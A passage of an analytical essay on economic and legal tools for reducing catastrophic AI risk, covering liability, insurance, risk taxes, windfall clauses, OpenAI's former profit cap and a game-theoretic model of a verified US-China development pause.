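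The proposal also faces legal obstacles. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. In the example the multiple is 900. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), also by Trout, objects that the damages would send developers a noisy signal about which risks to reduce. Weil thinks legislation is a more likely route than court decisions. Legislation could also set the rule in advance, whereas early lawsuits might take longer than an intelligence explosion.

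Other lawyers see liability as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the central problem directly, because developers don't bear the cost of the risks they create. That is a good argument for charging developers for risk, but it doesn't justify waiting until after an accident to charge them.

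### What insurers cover and exclude

An insurer sets its price beforehand and loses money if it underestimates the risk. But insurers are withdrawing from AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that AI exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injury and property damage, and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, says they are writing AI out of policies faster than they write it in (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Some insurers do sell new products, such as the AI liability cover from Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB cited in *Acting with AI* (2026).

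Insurance policies have long excluded some catastrophes. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the main ways AI might do enormous damage.

The developers have little insurance. People quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* said OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, though another person said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only 0.03% of the harm in the example. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that losses from a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes'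 *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Insurance works best for many small, independent risks. If 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of a claim, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the customers rely on the same AI model, one failure could produce 1,000 claims at once. Insurers also have few past AI losses to estimate the odds from.

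Extinction can't be insured because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. Premiums wouldn't discourage the risk either, since an insurer that will never have to pay can offer cover for almost nothing. In its S-1 filing, Anthropic lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers of its technology (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Trout hopes that precautions against survivable catastrophes would also make extinction less likely. They would if both had the same causes, but insurers would have no reason to look for a danger that could cause extinction without first causing smaller disasters.

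### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

A government could require developers to buy insurance. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover commercially. In the example, fairly priced cover for that amount would cost $200 million and raise the company's expected cost from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, still well below the $2 billion gain.

Insurance would therefore do little about the asset limit. It could do more by giving a cautious outsider a say in the release. Trout expects insurers to demand premiums above 10% of the cover for such an unfamiliar risk, which would be more than $2 billion a year here. Such a premium would deter the early release only if the company could avoid it by waiting, because the company would pay a flat annual premium whether it waited or not.

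The United States has required nuclear operators to carry financial protection since the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. It now works in three layers:

1. Each operator buys $500 million of private insurance for its site.
2. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion.
3. Above that amount the operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides how to help the victims.

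In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout recommends a similar regime for AI. Frontier developers would have strict but limited liability for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Victims would have no claim against anyone else, and developers would have to carry insurance for this liability.

The second layer gives nuclear operators a reason to care about each other's safety. Suppose a similar scheme required each of five AI developers to contribute $20 billion after a catastrophe caused by any of them. If developer B had a 1% chance of causing one, developer A's expected cost from that risk would be $200 million, so A would want someone to inspect B. But there are over 90 American reactors and only a few frontier AI developers, so a shared layer for AI would spread the cost much less widely.

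The cap also writes the asset limit into law. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, which is more than ten times what Price–Anderson makes available. The American cap helped build a new industry, so lawmakers who want to slow AI development have less reason to offer one.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout warns against a broad rule requiring AI companies to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for every kind of AI accident. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, and the largest companies would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent. Trout prefers a single specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. With several competing insurers, if one paid for research that made its customers safer, rivals would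 offer those customers a lower price.

The precedent for a mutual insurer of AI developers is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums to what it finds. An AI mutual would be harder to run, because its inspectors would learn the secrets of competing companies. The risk from AI also changes with every new model, whereas the risk from a reactor stays much the same for decades. Trout works for an AI insurer and so has a commercial interest in the argument.

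Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants insurance to speed AI up rather than slow it down. Cheaper cover would help businesses adopt AI, but if the lower price came from a public subsidy, developers and their customers would pay less than the full price of the risk.

### Charging before the release

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout suggests that the government insure what private insurers won't, at a price based on the risk. The government would charge the company in the example $9 billion to cover the $900 billion of harm that the company could never pay for. A company with $100 billion can afford that, and the charge makes early release unprofitable. Insurance against extinction would never pay out, so the charge would really be a Pigouvian tax, and the government could spend the proceeds on safety.

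A tax on risk gets around the asset limit by charging for expected harm in advance instead of actual harm afterwards. But somebody has to estimate the probability. If the company persuaded the government that the chance of catastrophe was only 0.1%, the charge would fall to $900 million. The company also expects to lose $1 billion of its own, so its total cost would be $1.9 billion and it would go ahead. The tax therefore gives developers a new reason to hide what they know about their models.

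Tan shows that liability would raise the value an AI must have before a player in a race deploys it. In the earlier example, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs each player 100 and the AI works with probability 0.8. Once the AI is worth more than 12.5, a player that fears a rival deploys it. If the player that deploys must also pay a private liability *L* when its AI fails, this threshold rises to (10 + 0.2*L*)/0.8. A liability of 100 raises it to 37.5 and a liability of 200 to 62.5, the value at which the two players together break even. Tan calls the requirement to pay 200 the double liability rule, because the payment has to be twice what the catastrophe costs each player.

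Unlike the catastrophe, this cost falls only on the player that deploys, so even a small liability delays the race somewhat. But it has to apply to both players. If an American court can impose a liability of 200 on A but not on a foreign rival, A waits until the AI is worth 62.5 while the rival still deploys at 12.5.

To make sure the money exists, Tan would have developers put it up before release. They could place it in escrow with an independent custodian or use a catastrophe bond, which holds it in a separate legal entity. A developer would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. In an ordinary catastrophe bond, outside investors put up the money and lose it if a specified disaster happens. That works more like insurance, because the risk affects the developer only through the interest it pays those investors.

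Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin. But the formula assumes that the developer loses its deposit only if its AI fails, whereas under the proposal it would lose the deposit for deploying without a certificate, which makes the loss certain. A certain loss of 40 raises the threshold to 62.5, as does a one-in-five chance of losing 200. The deposit could therefore be much smaller than Tan's rule suggests, though it would still be huge for a global catastrophe. A developer with a certificate would lose nothing, so the scheme would depend on how good the certifier was. Tan also admits that a leader who expects total dominance may gladly forfeit the deposit, so Tan would combine liability with a windfall clause that shares the prize.

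A government could also limit the total risk and let developers trade permits for it. Suppose developers A and B each run a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, and the government issues permits for 1.5% in total, half to each. A can remove half a percentage point of risk for $1 billion, while B would need $5 billion. If each removes a quarter of a point, they spend $3 billion between them. If A removes the whole half point and sells its spare permits to B, they spend $1 billion.

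The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit on quantity is safer than a tax when harm rises steeply as the quantity grows, which may well describe AI. But nobody can measure a percentage point of catastrophic risk the way regulators measure a tonne of sulphur dioxide. A government could issue permits for computing power instead. Those would be much easier to check, but they would give developers no reason to use the computing power more safely, and the richest company could buy most of them.

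### A matchmaker that taxes speed

No authority can tax every developer in the world. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposed in June that developers could pay such a tax voluntarily in return for a service:

1. A matchmaker finds two developers that would gain by sharing computing power, data or discoveries, and arranges the deal.
2. The deal makes both developers' AI more valuable, so they deploy it sooner and have less time for safety research.
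3. The matchmaker charges them a fee equal to the expected harm from this lost time, and each pays half.
4. The fee goes into a fund for safety research, which makes each year of work on safety more productive.
5. As AI becomes safer, the suicide region in Tan's model shrinks and eventually disappears.

The developers could make the same deal without the matchmaker, but they would have to find what fits together, agree on intellectual property and check that the other side keeps to the agreement. Kapelko assumes that doing this themselves would cost them more than the matchmaker's fee. A pair that used the matchmaker once and then traded directly would lose access to future deals.

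Joining is worthwhile only if the gain from a deal exceeds the fee. Kapelko says this holds "with substantial margin" for large developers, but gives no figures. The fee is 2*gλqD*/*μ*, where *g* is the proportion by which the deal raises the value of the developers' AI, *λ* is the annual rate of safety learning, *q* is the chance that the AI fails, *D* is the cost of the catastrophe and *μ* is the annual growth rate of the AI's value.

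Suppose *g* is 10%, the other two rates and *q* are all 0.2, *D* is 100 and each developer's AI is worth 25. The deal is worth 5 to the pair and the fee is 4, so they join. If *D* is 200, the fee is 8 and they refuse. A more productive deal, with a higher *g*, wouldn't help, because the gain and the fee would rise in the same proportion. At these rates, the developers join only if their AI is together worth more than 40% of the cost of the catastrophe. Two companies with AI worth $1 trillion each would refuse if the catastrophe cost more than $5 trillion, about a twentieth of the world's annual output. The participation constraint therefore fails when the danger is greatest, unless the matchmaker charges less than the harm it causes.

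The budget claim is also weak because the fee equals the added harm in money, but the research it buys may not remove that much harm. In the example, the deal brings deployment forward by a year. If the developers would otherwise have had eight years for safety research, they now have seven, and research has to go a seventh faster to make the AI as safe as before. The formula doesn't guarantee that a fee of 4 buys this, so Kapelko's conclusion that even the first deal brings a social benefit doesn't follow. The calculation also treats the matchmaker's running costs as negligible.

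Kapelko examines one way the money could do harm, which is by funding safety research that may also make AI more capable. Above a certain degree of overlap between safety and capabilities research, arranging more deals can't close the suicide region in time. The matchmaker would therefore finance only projects with a low measured overlap. Kapelko also claims that the fee grows with the value of AI, so the fund keeps up with faster progress. But the fee formula doesn't contain that value, and it divides by the growth rate, so faster growth lowers the fee.

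The members would vote on the fee that they themselves pay. The threat of exclusion from future deals also does little to deter a developer that expects to win the race soon. The proposal's useful idea is to attach the charge to something developers want. A government that controls access to large data centres or public contracts could do the same without speeding up the race.

### Safety spending by model providers and their customers

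Companies already lose money when their AI causes everyday harms, such as bad advice from a chatbot, because customers leave and regulators impose fines. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how this affects one AI provider and several competing firms that build products on its system. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the price of access. The firms then choose their own safety spending and compete for customers. In the main version, only the firms pay when something goes wrong.

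The provider may spend too little on safety because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. Suppose spending another $1 million would save each of ten firms $150,000, or $1.5 million in total. If the provider can recover only half of that through higher prices, it gets $750,000 and doesn't spend the money. Together, the firms would be willing to pay more, but each bargains separately.

The firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. When the provider spends more on safety, the firms spend less, but overall safety doesn't fall.

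Tsoy found that minimum safety standards and higher fines never reduce overall safety spending, although a very strict standard may drive the provider out of the market. A publicly funded subsidy to the provider can correct the bargaining problem. These results assume perfect enforcement, and the model deliberately excludes catastrophic risk. The finding about the provider probably extends to catastrophic risk, because a frontier developer that prevents a catastrophe can recover even less of the benefit from its customers. The finding about competition probably doesn't, since a firm wins no customers by preventing a disaster that would also have hit its rivals.

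### Private regulators under public targets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, proposes a way to regulate AI when a government knows what outcome it wants but may not know how to test for it. The government sets targets, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and licenses private regulators that show they can meet them. Every AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods of oversight, and the government withdraws the licence of any that misses its targets.

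Companies may choose the most lenient regulator, much as plants in Gujarat got favourable readings from auditors they hired. Targets are also a weak defence against rare catastrophes, because a regulator that ignores a 1% annual risk has about a 90% chance of going ten years without missing a target.

Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han examined how the government should pay such regulators in *Both Eyes Open* (2023), using an evolutionary model in which companies and regulators copy whatever earns the most. They found that paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can fail, because companies learn to behave safely under a careful regulator and unsafely under a careless one. The careful regulator then catches nobody and earns no bounties. They recommend "vigilant" incentives instead, under which every regulator gets a reward unless the government finds that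 it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

Suppose careful oversight costs a regulator 1 and the reward is 5. With bounties, a careful regulator gets −1 and a careless one gets 0, so careful oversight disappears. With vigilant incentives, the careful regulator gets 4, and the careless one gets 5 minus 5 times the probability that the government discovers its failure. Careful oversight is more profitable if that probability is above 20%. The government therefore still needs its own inspectors, though they can check a sample of the regulators' work instead of every model.

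Lawmakers have been slow to take up the idea. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. It stalled in committee that year. The protection was meant to persuade companies to join, but it would also have reduced what they stood to lose from an accident. An insurer has reason to be careful because it must pay part of the damages if it approves a dangerous model, while a private certifier has comparable reason only if it loses its fee or licence when it is wrong.

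## Sharing the gains from AI in advance

Liability and charges for risk make it more expensive to win a race recklessly. Rivals could also agree in advance to share the prize, which would leave the loser better off. A developer takes risks to win because winning is worth more to it than losing, so a smaller gap between the two gives it less reason to take those risks.

Suppose two equally capable rivals compete for a prize of 100. If the winner takes everything, winning is worth 100 more than losing. If they agree in advance to a 60–40 split, winning is worth only 20 more. Each rival's average payoff is 50 in both cases, so neither loses by agreeing to the split.

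Now suppose one rival can skip a safety test. Skipping it raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, but may cause a disaster that destroys the prize for both. If the winner takes everything, skipping the test raises the rival's expected payoff from 50 to 60, ignoring the risk of disaster, so it gains as long as that risk is below about 17%. With the 60–40 split, its expected payoff rises only to 52, so it gains only if the risk is below about 4%.

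Tan reaches a similar result for the decision to deploy. In the earlier example, where deployment costs 10 and the AI works with probability 0.8, fear of a rival leads a player to deploy once the AI is worth 12.5. If the follower receives a share *S* of the AI's value, this threshold rises to 10/(0.8 × (1 − 2*S*)). A 25% share raises the threshold to 25, and a 40% share raises it to 62.5, the value at which the two players together break even. So a 60–40 split is just enough to close the suicide region in this example. A worse catastrophe requires a larger share, but never more than half.

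With an equal split, neither player rushes, because whoever deploys bears the deployment cost of 10 and gets no more of the prize than its rival. But each would rather let the other deploy, which could delay a useful AI. Tan considers too much delay safer than too little when nobody knows the true risk. The players could avoid this delay by splitting the deployment cost as well. Each would then gain from deployment only when the AI was worth more than 62.5, which is also when their combined gain is positive.

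### The windfall clause

The best-known proposal for sharing the gains comes from O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*. A company would promise to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI, and would sign before it had a serious prospect of earning them. The amount depends on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The report gives an illustrative scale:

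| Annual profits as a share of world product | Share of the profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The bands work like those of an income tax. A company whose profits equaled 2% of world product would donate about a tenth of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% band. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06% of world product and would have owed nothing.

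The promise would be a binding contract with a separate organisation, called a distributor, that receives and spends the money. Directors have a duty to act in their company's interests, but American courts generally judge their decisions by what they could expect at the time. The report imagines a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. But because the windfall is unlikely and future costs count for less today, the promise would have cost the company only about $650 million in 2019.

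This scale would do little to slow a race, because a company whose profits equalled a tenth of world product would still keep about 82% of them. The clause was meant instead to spread the wealth from AI and compensate people who lose their jobs to it.

### When rivals would sign

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a much stronger clause in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Like an assurance contract, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. If the winner has to donate the whole prize to causes that all the developers value equally, none of them cares who wins, so they all take every precaution.

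Developers will sign if they value the donated prize more than their chances in the race. In the earlier example of two bitter enemies who know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster is about 42%. Each wins half the time, so its expected payoff is about 29% of the value of a safe victory. Each would rather give the whole prize away than race if it values a donated prize at more than 29% of one it keeps. If the rivals are half as hostile, the race is safer and this threshold rises to 58%. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to sign when the race is most dangerous, which is when Kapelko's matchmaker loses its members.

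If each developer could choose which causes it donated to, it would still want to win so that those causes got the money. The developers would therefore have to agree on the recipients in advance.

Bova and colleagues also concluded that a developer would rarely want to leave the agreement after learning who was ahead. A leader with a close rival benefits from the clause, because it can stay ahead without giving up safety. But a leader so far ahead that it can take every precaution anyway gains nothing from the clause and loses the donation. In the example with bitter enemies, the leader is this far ahead in a quarter of all races. The developer most likely to earn a windfall may therefore be the one with the most reason to withdraw.

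### Evasion and enforcement

O'Keefe and colleagues considered several ways a company might avoid paying:

- It could move profits to a subsidiary, so the contract should count the profits of the whole corporate group.
- It could pay the money out to shareholders first, but the law doesn't let a company pay dividends out of money it owes.
- It could sell its AI to a company that hasn't signed, but the proceeds would count as profit, so a fair price would trigger the same obligation.

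A company could also break the contract openly. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* questions whether courts would award enough damages. If a company cancelled the contract while a windfall still looked unlikely, a court might decide that the distributor had lost only the expected value of the promise at that time, which in the example above is $650 million instead of $488 billion a year. The low expected cost that makes the clause easy to sign would then also make it cheap to break. The contract could include its own rule for calculating damages, but there is a significant risk that English courts would reject it as a penalty. *England & Wales & Windfalls* identifies further differences from Delaware law that could make a clause hard to enforce in the United Kingdom.

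A company with a windfall might also be too powerful for any court to control. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it could bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the windfall's distributors part-ownership of the company and access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. These measures would help if the company had better lawyers, but they wouldn't work if it stopped obeying the law.

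### What companies have promised instead

No frontier developer has publicly adopted a windfall clause. The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's promise in October 2026 to put at least 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Rao noted in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (2026) that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while reactions to AI were becoming more negative. O'Keefe and colleagues had expected companies to share their gains partly to make hostile regulation less likely.

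The fund is part of Anthropic, which has said little about what the fund will support, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. By late November it held 846.8 million shares worth about $74 billion, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*. The seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their own shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the public offering price. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the value of all this giving depends on the share price.

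One advantage of the fund over a windfall clause is that Anthropic has handed over the shares before anyone knows who will win. But a 5% stake hardly changes what winning is worth to the other shareholders. Anthropic's founders will also have more to give to the causes they care about if Anthropic wins, so a generous founder may want to win just as much as a selfish one.

### OpenAI's profit cap

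OpenAI once had a stricter rule. When it created a for-profit company under its nonprofit parent in 2019, it capped its first investors' total payout at 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. O'Keefe and colleagues cited this cap as a precedent for their clause.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped structure with ordinary shares, which have no upper limit on returns. Share buyers had just valued the company at $500 billion. The nonprofit kept control and received about 26% of the company, with a right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Sam Altman had argued that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate the development of artificial general intelligence, but not with many strong competitors. Investors also wanted the change, and SoftBank had made part of its funding conditional on it. O'Keefe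 and colleagues had warned that investors might prefer companies without such obligations.

If OpenAI does moderately well, the nonprofit may get more from its 26% stake than it would have under the cap, because investors would have taken most of the profits until they reached their limits. But the cap was meant for enormous profits, and in that case the nonprofit would have received nearly everything above the limits. It now gets about a quarter, plus any extra shares. OpenAI thus gave up the promise once the very large gains it was meant for looked possible. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also no longer includes a clause that limited Microsoft's rights if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

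The cap was supposed to benefit humanity, but the public had no contract to enforce. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, negotiated conditions and let the restructuring go ahead. Elon Musk challenged the restructuring in court, and a judge allowed a jury trial on his claims that it was illegal, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). A windfall clause might last longer than the cap did, because a company can't change a contract with an outside distributor without the distributor's consent.

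### The sprint before deployment

Rivals may still need to share the prize even if they can inspect each other. Being able to check gives them less to fear, but Tan argues that inspections keep the race calm only while nobody is close to deployment. When inspectors report that one player is nearly ready, the other learns that it is about to lose everything and may deploy an unfinished system first. Tan doesn't model the inspections formally, but the argument is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a team gives up safety when it sees a close rival.

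Sharing the prize is meant to remove the reason for this final sprint. Suppose the AI in Tan's example is worth 25, and the player that is behind could deploy a system just as likely to work. If the winner takes everything, that player expects −10 from deploying first and −20 from letting its rival do so, so it deploys. If the follower gets 40% of the prize, that player expects −18 from deploying first and −12 from waiting, so it does better to wait.

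This works only if the agreement also binds the player that is behind. If that player could deploy first and keep the whole prize, it would again expect −10, which is better than the −12 from waiting, even if it fully trusted its rival to share. Inspectors can confirm who has deployed an AI, but somebody still has to make the winner share the prize.

### Deals that exist only before the outcome is known

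The 60–40 split helped the rivals by making them more careful. If they dislike risk, they can gain from sharing even when it doesn't change how they behave. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares such a deal to insuring a house against lightning, which the owner has to do before lightning strikes.

Suppose one of A and B will end up with 100 units of resources and the other with 25, and each is equally likely to get the larger amount. Each values an amount of resources at its square root, so each additional unit is worth less to it than the last. Without a deal, each has an expected value of (10 + 5)/2, or 7.5. If they agree to share equally, each is certain to get 62.5 units, which it values at about 7.9. Both prefer the deal, although the total is still 125 units. But once A knows it will get 100 units, which it values at 10, it will refuse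 the deal.

Forethought applies this to the United States and China. In its example, the winner of the race gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. Each government values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The table shows the smallest guaranteed amount each would accept instead of racing, and how much of the 10,000 is left for them to bargain over.

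| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An even split is acceptable to both sides if the American chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. On average, waiting reduces the gains, because a shift in the odds away from even lowers them more than an equal shift towards even raises them. The side that is behind can therefore offer the leader better terms for an early agreement and still be better off than if it waited.

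The calculation assumes that the two governments agree on the odds. If each thought its own chance of winning was above 92%, no division would satisfy both. Such extreme overconfidence is unlikely, but the limit is lower if the governments dislike risk less. If they valued resources at their square root, as A and B do, the limit would be about 70%.

### The case against deciding early

An early deal may commit people to terms they would reject once they understood them better. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Governments that sign away a share of all future resources could make a similar mistake, because they don't yet know what those resources will be or what they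 will want to do with them.

Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can commit in advance, and letting a court or a future AI system cancel deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. States could also make deals that last for a fixed period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed a review after 30 years, which may have helped its signatories agree before they knew what Antarctica's resources were worth. But if a deal on AI were about to expire, each side might race to become stronger before the next negotiation.

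Forethought's basic case for such deals is that they benefit everyone who signs and harm nobody else. The second claim is doubtful for an agreement between two great powers, since dividing the future between the United States and China could leave little for other countries. A windfall clause could pay people everywhere. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this one of its main advantages over a tax, which mostly benefits the country that collects it.

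### Collecting from the winner

A state that is about to win has a strong reason to break the deal and little to fear from sanctions or a damaged reputation. Forethought considers several ways to hold it to its promise:

- The two sides could grow in step and retaliate against small breaches. Each must be able to observe the other's strength, and no single breach can be decisive. A state that gained a decisive advantage in secret could escape this check.
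- Each side could give AI systems the power to punish its own government for breaking the deal. The other side would have to verify that those systems would really do so.
- They could jointly build an independent force, controlled by AI systems, to enforce the terms. Both sides would have to trust a force strong enough to defeat either of them.
- They could merge some functions or develop frontier AI together, so that neither could easily carry on alone.

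Forethought is fairly unsure whether any of these would work, but more hopeful than not. The first depends on detecting a breach early enough to respond, and the next two depend on AI systems that both governments can inspect and trust. Those systems would have to be reliable before the intelligence explosion had gone far, so the governments would have little time to test them.

The loser is better off if it already holds its share when the race ends. Companies could exchange shares now, though antitrust authorities might object, and states could hold voting shares in a joint project. To break the deal, the winner would then have to seize the loser's share instead of just withholding payment. That protects the loser as long as the winner depends on courts, or on employees and officials who would refuse to help with the seizure.

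## A verified pause between the United States and China

Companies that sign a pause contract or a windfall clause can ask a court to enforce it. The United States and China would have to enforce a pause themselves, by detecting each other's breaches and responding to them. Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game.

Suppose both countries have stopped improving their frontier models, and one of them considers resuming in secret. Compared with keeping the agreement, it gains *G* if the other country doesn't notice in time, and loses *L* if the other country notices in time and responds. If the probability of timely detection is *p*, cheating has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is negative when *p* is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). For example, when *G* is 4 and *L* is 6, inspectors can deter cheating if they have more than a 40% chance of catching it in time.

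No single verification method has to be sufficient on its own. If three independent methods each have a 20% chance of exposing a secret project, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them will.

The speed of detection matters too, because finding a secret project is useless once the cheat has a decisive lead. Suppose inspectors have a 6% chance each month of finding a secret project. If the project needs 12 months to succeed, they have a 52% chance of finding it in time, which in this example is enough to deter cheating. If it needs only six months, their chance falls to 31%, and cheating becomes worthwhile. The amount of inspection an agreement needs therefore depends on the response window, the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance before it becomes decisive.

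### How a pause runs out of time

Gan, who also modeled how domestic limits can raise global risk, calculates how the response window changes during a pause. As before, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The follower progresses through its own research, which speeds up as it gets more computing power and better models. It also benefits from advances that spread from the leader, which close 10.6% of the remaining capability gap each month.

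During the pause, both countries stop research on capabilities and continue research on safety. The gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the speed of research grows with its square root, so research could go twice as fast after a year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore catches up sooner:

| Month of the pause in which the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to catch the leader |
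|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

If the leader can restart its own research immediately, these catch-up times are also its response windows.

Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats undetected gets 3.2 and leaves the other with 0.6. If the other country finds out in time, it resumes its own research and both get 1. Compared with pausing, cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so the chance of timely detection needed to deter cheating is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. If inspectors have 12 months to find a secret project, they have that chance even if finding one would take them 31 months on average.

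An agreement has to deter violations and give both countries a reason to join. Deterrence requires enough monitoring to reach the 32% chance of detection within the response window. If the window halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will join if monitoring lowers its payoff by more than 1.5.

At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, spending 1.5 on monitoring is enough to reach the required chance in 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause. After that, effective monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the pause, so the agreement can no longer hold.

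Two changes would make it last longer:

- **Cheaper monitoring.** At half the cost, the countries can afford twice as much monitoring, so a window of about 3.4 months is enough. The agreement then holds until month 31.8. The planned pause ends at month 36, and from month 31.8 a cheat no longer has time to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule, so Gan's game stops there.
- **Matched safety research.** The follower could agree to do as much safety research as the leader and let inspectors check. In Gan's simulation this cuts the risk left after a 36-month pause by about a third, which raises the payoff from a joint pause to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, the required chance of detection falls to 27%, and each country will pay slightly more for monitoring. A 5.4-month window is then enough, and the agreement holds until month 25.5.

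A delay in restarting has the opposite effect. If the leader needs a month to restart after discovering a breach, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. The payoffs are invented, and the dates are sensitive to them. In the main example, governments believe that a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. If they instead believed the model's own figure of 80%, a leader that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The agreement could then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race less deadly.

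Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, because even after both countries have accepted inspectors, each does best to cheat if it is sure the other will. A pause can hold when the two conditions are met, but the countries may still not choose it.

With just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which at the start of the pause would cost each country over three times what it gains from pausing. A government that fears its rival is reckless enough to cheat anyway would want the stronger monitoring but might be unable to get it.

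The model also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts at month 36 and is still the first to reach AI that outperforms the best human experts. Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use it for cyberattacks.

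The more robust result is that a visible lead is a poor guide to how much time a country has. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. In the main example, that is too short for any agreement. If neither country added chips during the pause, the response window would stop shrinking, so a pause lasts longer if it also limits the supply of computing power.

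Nuclear inspectors already adapt their schedule to the time a cheat would need to make a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the diversion of weapon-ready plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, but allows itself a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing. Gan suggests an AI agreement in which the deadline for detecting violations gets shorter as the pause goes on.

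### Three things a treaty could limit

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to regulate AI together. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown" that would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of one year. The two countries first move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can audit. They then gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability, pause in about 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in about 2040.

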